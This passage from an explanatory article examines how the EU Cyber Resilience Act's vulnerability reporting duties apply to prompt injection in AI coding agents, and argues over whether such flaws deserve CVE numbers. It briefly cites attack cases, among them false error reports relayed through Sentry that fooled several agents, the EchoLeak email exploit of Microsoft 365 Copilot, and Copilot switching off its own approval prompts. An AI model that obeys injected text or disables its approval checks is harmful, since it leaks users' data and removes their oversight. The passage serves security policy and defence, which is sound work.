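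The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also apply to products already on the market. When a maker learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

1. It sends an early warning within 24 hours.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available.

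The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Prompt injection fits that definition. But the reporting duty applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. Simakov's test on her own copy of Cursor would not trigger it. Cursor's maker would probably have to report the vulnerability if it had reliable evidence that a criminal had used the same kind of ticket to steal a company's keys.

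Several points are untested, because the reporting duties are only about three months old and the main duties haven't begun:

- **Known vulnerabilities.** Every maker of a coding agent knows about prompt injection, so a literal reading of the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could keep all these products off the market. Regulators are unlikely to read it that way, since the Act ties its requirements to each product's risk assessment. They would still have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.
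- **Models from another company.** The Act includes remote processing that a product needs in order to work, if the maker designed it or is responsible for its design. Anthropic's own model probably counts as part of Claude Code under that rule. It is less clear whether the same model counts as part of Cursor, whose maker rents access to it.
- **The final report.** For an ordinary bug, the measure is usually a patch. A vendor could respond to a prompt injection by blocking one wording, then file its final report while other wordings still worked.

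The Act separately requires makers to report severe incidents, including those that could introduce malicious code into a product. The unauthorised release of Cline might have triggered that duty if it had happened after September and Cline counted as commercial software. The company could have argued that OpenClaw, the program the release installed, was legitimate.

Vendors can report only what they know about. If an agent's log records a theft as the developer's own command, the customer and the vendor may not realise there was anything to report.

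### Whether prompt injection should get CVE numbers

A CVE number works best for a flaw that affects one product and can be fixed by updating it. OWASP's cheat sheet gives the example of CVE-2026-39313, a flaw in the mcp-framework package. Versions before 0.2.22 didn't limit how much memory a request could use, so a stranger could crash the server. A company can fix the flaw by finding and updating the older versions on its machines.

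Prompt injection doesn't have a clear boundary between affected and fixed versions. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded much less often than attacks on Opus 4.8, but some still worked. A CVE entry would have to list Opus 5 as either affected or fixed, and neither is accurate. A vendor may also change a hosted model without the customer installing anything.

It can also be unclear which product should get the number. Tenet's false error reports, for example, travelled through Sentry and worked on several agents. One number for the technique wouldn't identify a product to update. Numbering each combination of 20 agents and ten sources of text would produce 200 entries for largely the same weakness. Security staff might ignore them, or assume that closing an entry had solved the problem.

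The case for CVE numbers is that organisations already use them to decide what to fix, so a flaw without one is easy to overlook. If the vendor also calls the flaw intended behaviour, there may be no public record of it. Flaws have received CVE numbers even when customers had no patch to install. For example, Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, which let attackers extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, on its own servers, and the flaw was still assigned CVE-2025-32711.

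Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different things. A product flaw that lets injected text do harm can have a CVE number even if the model's tendency to follow that text can't. A workable test is whether the vendor could fix the problem with a change that works whatever the model outputs. Copilot's ability to switch off its own approval prompts would qualify, since the vendor can block its access to that setting, but no such change can keep a model from treating a false bug report as true. The general weakness belongs in a catalogue of weakness types, and CWE, a companion to the CVE list, already includes it as CWE-1427.

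This division would leave many successful injections without a CVE number, so anyone using the catalogue to measure risk would undercount them. For its 2026 list, OWASP gave a practitioner vote 75% of the weight and data from public vulnerability databases 25%. The data included 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti reports that practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but that it would have fallen out of the top ten if OWASP had used the records alone.

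OWASP's contributors attribute the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work hard on prompt injection and fewer clean exploits reach the databases. That may be part of the reason, but the count would also be low if vendors declined to register these flaws, or if nobody could say which product was at fault. The records don't show which of these explanations apply, so the low count is weak evidence that defences are working.
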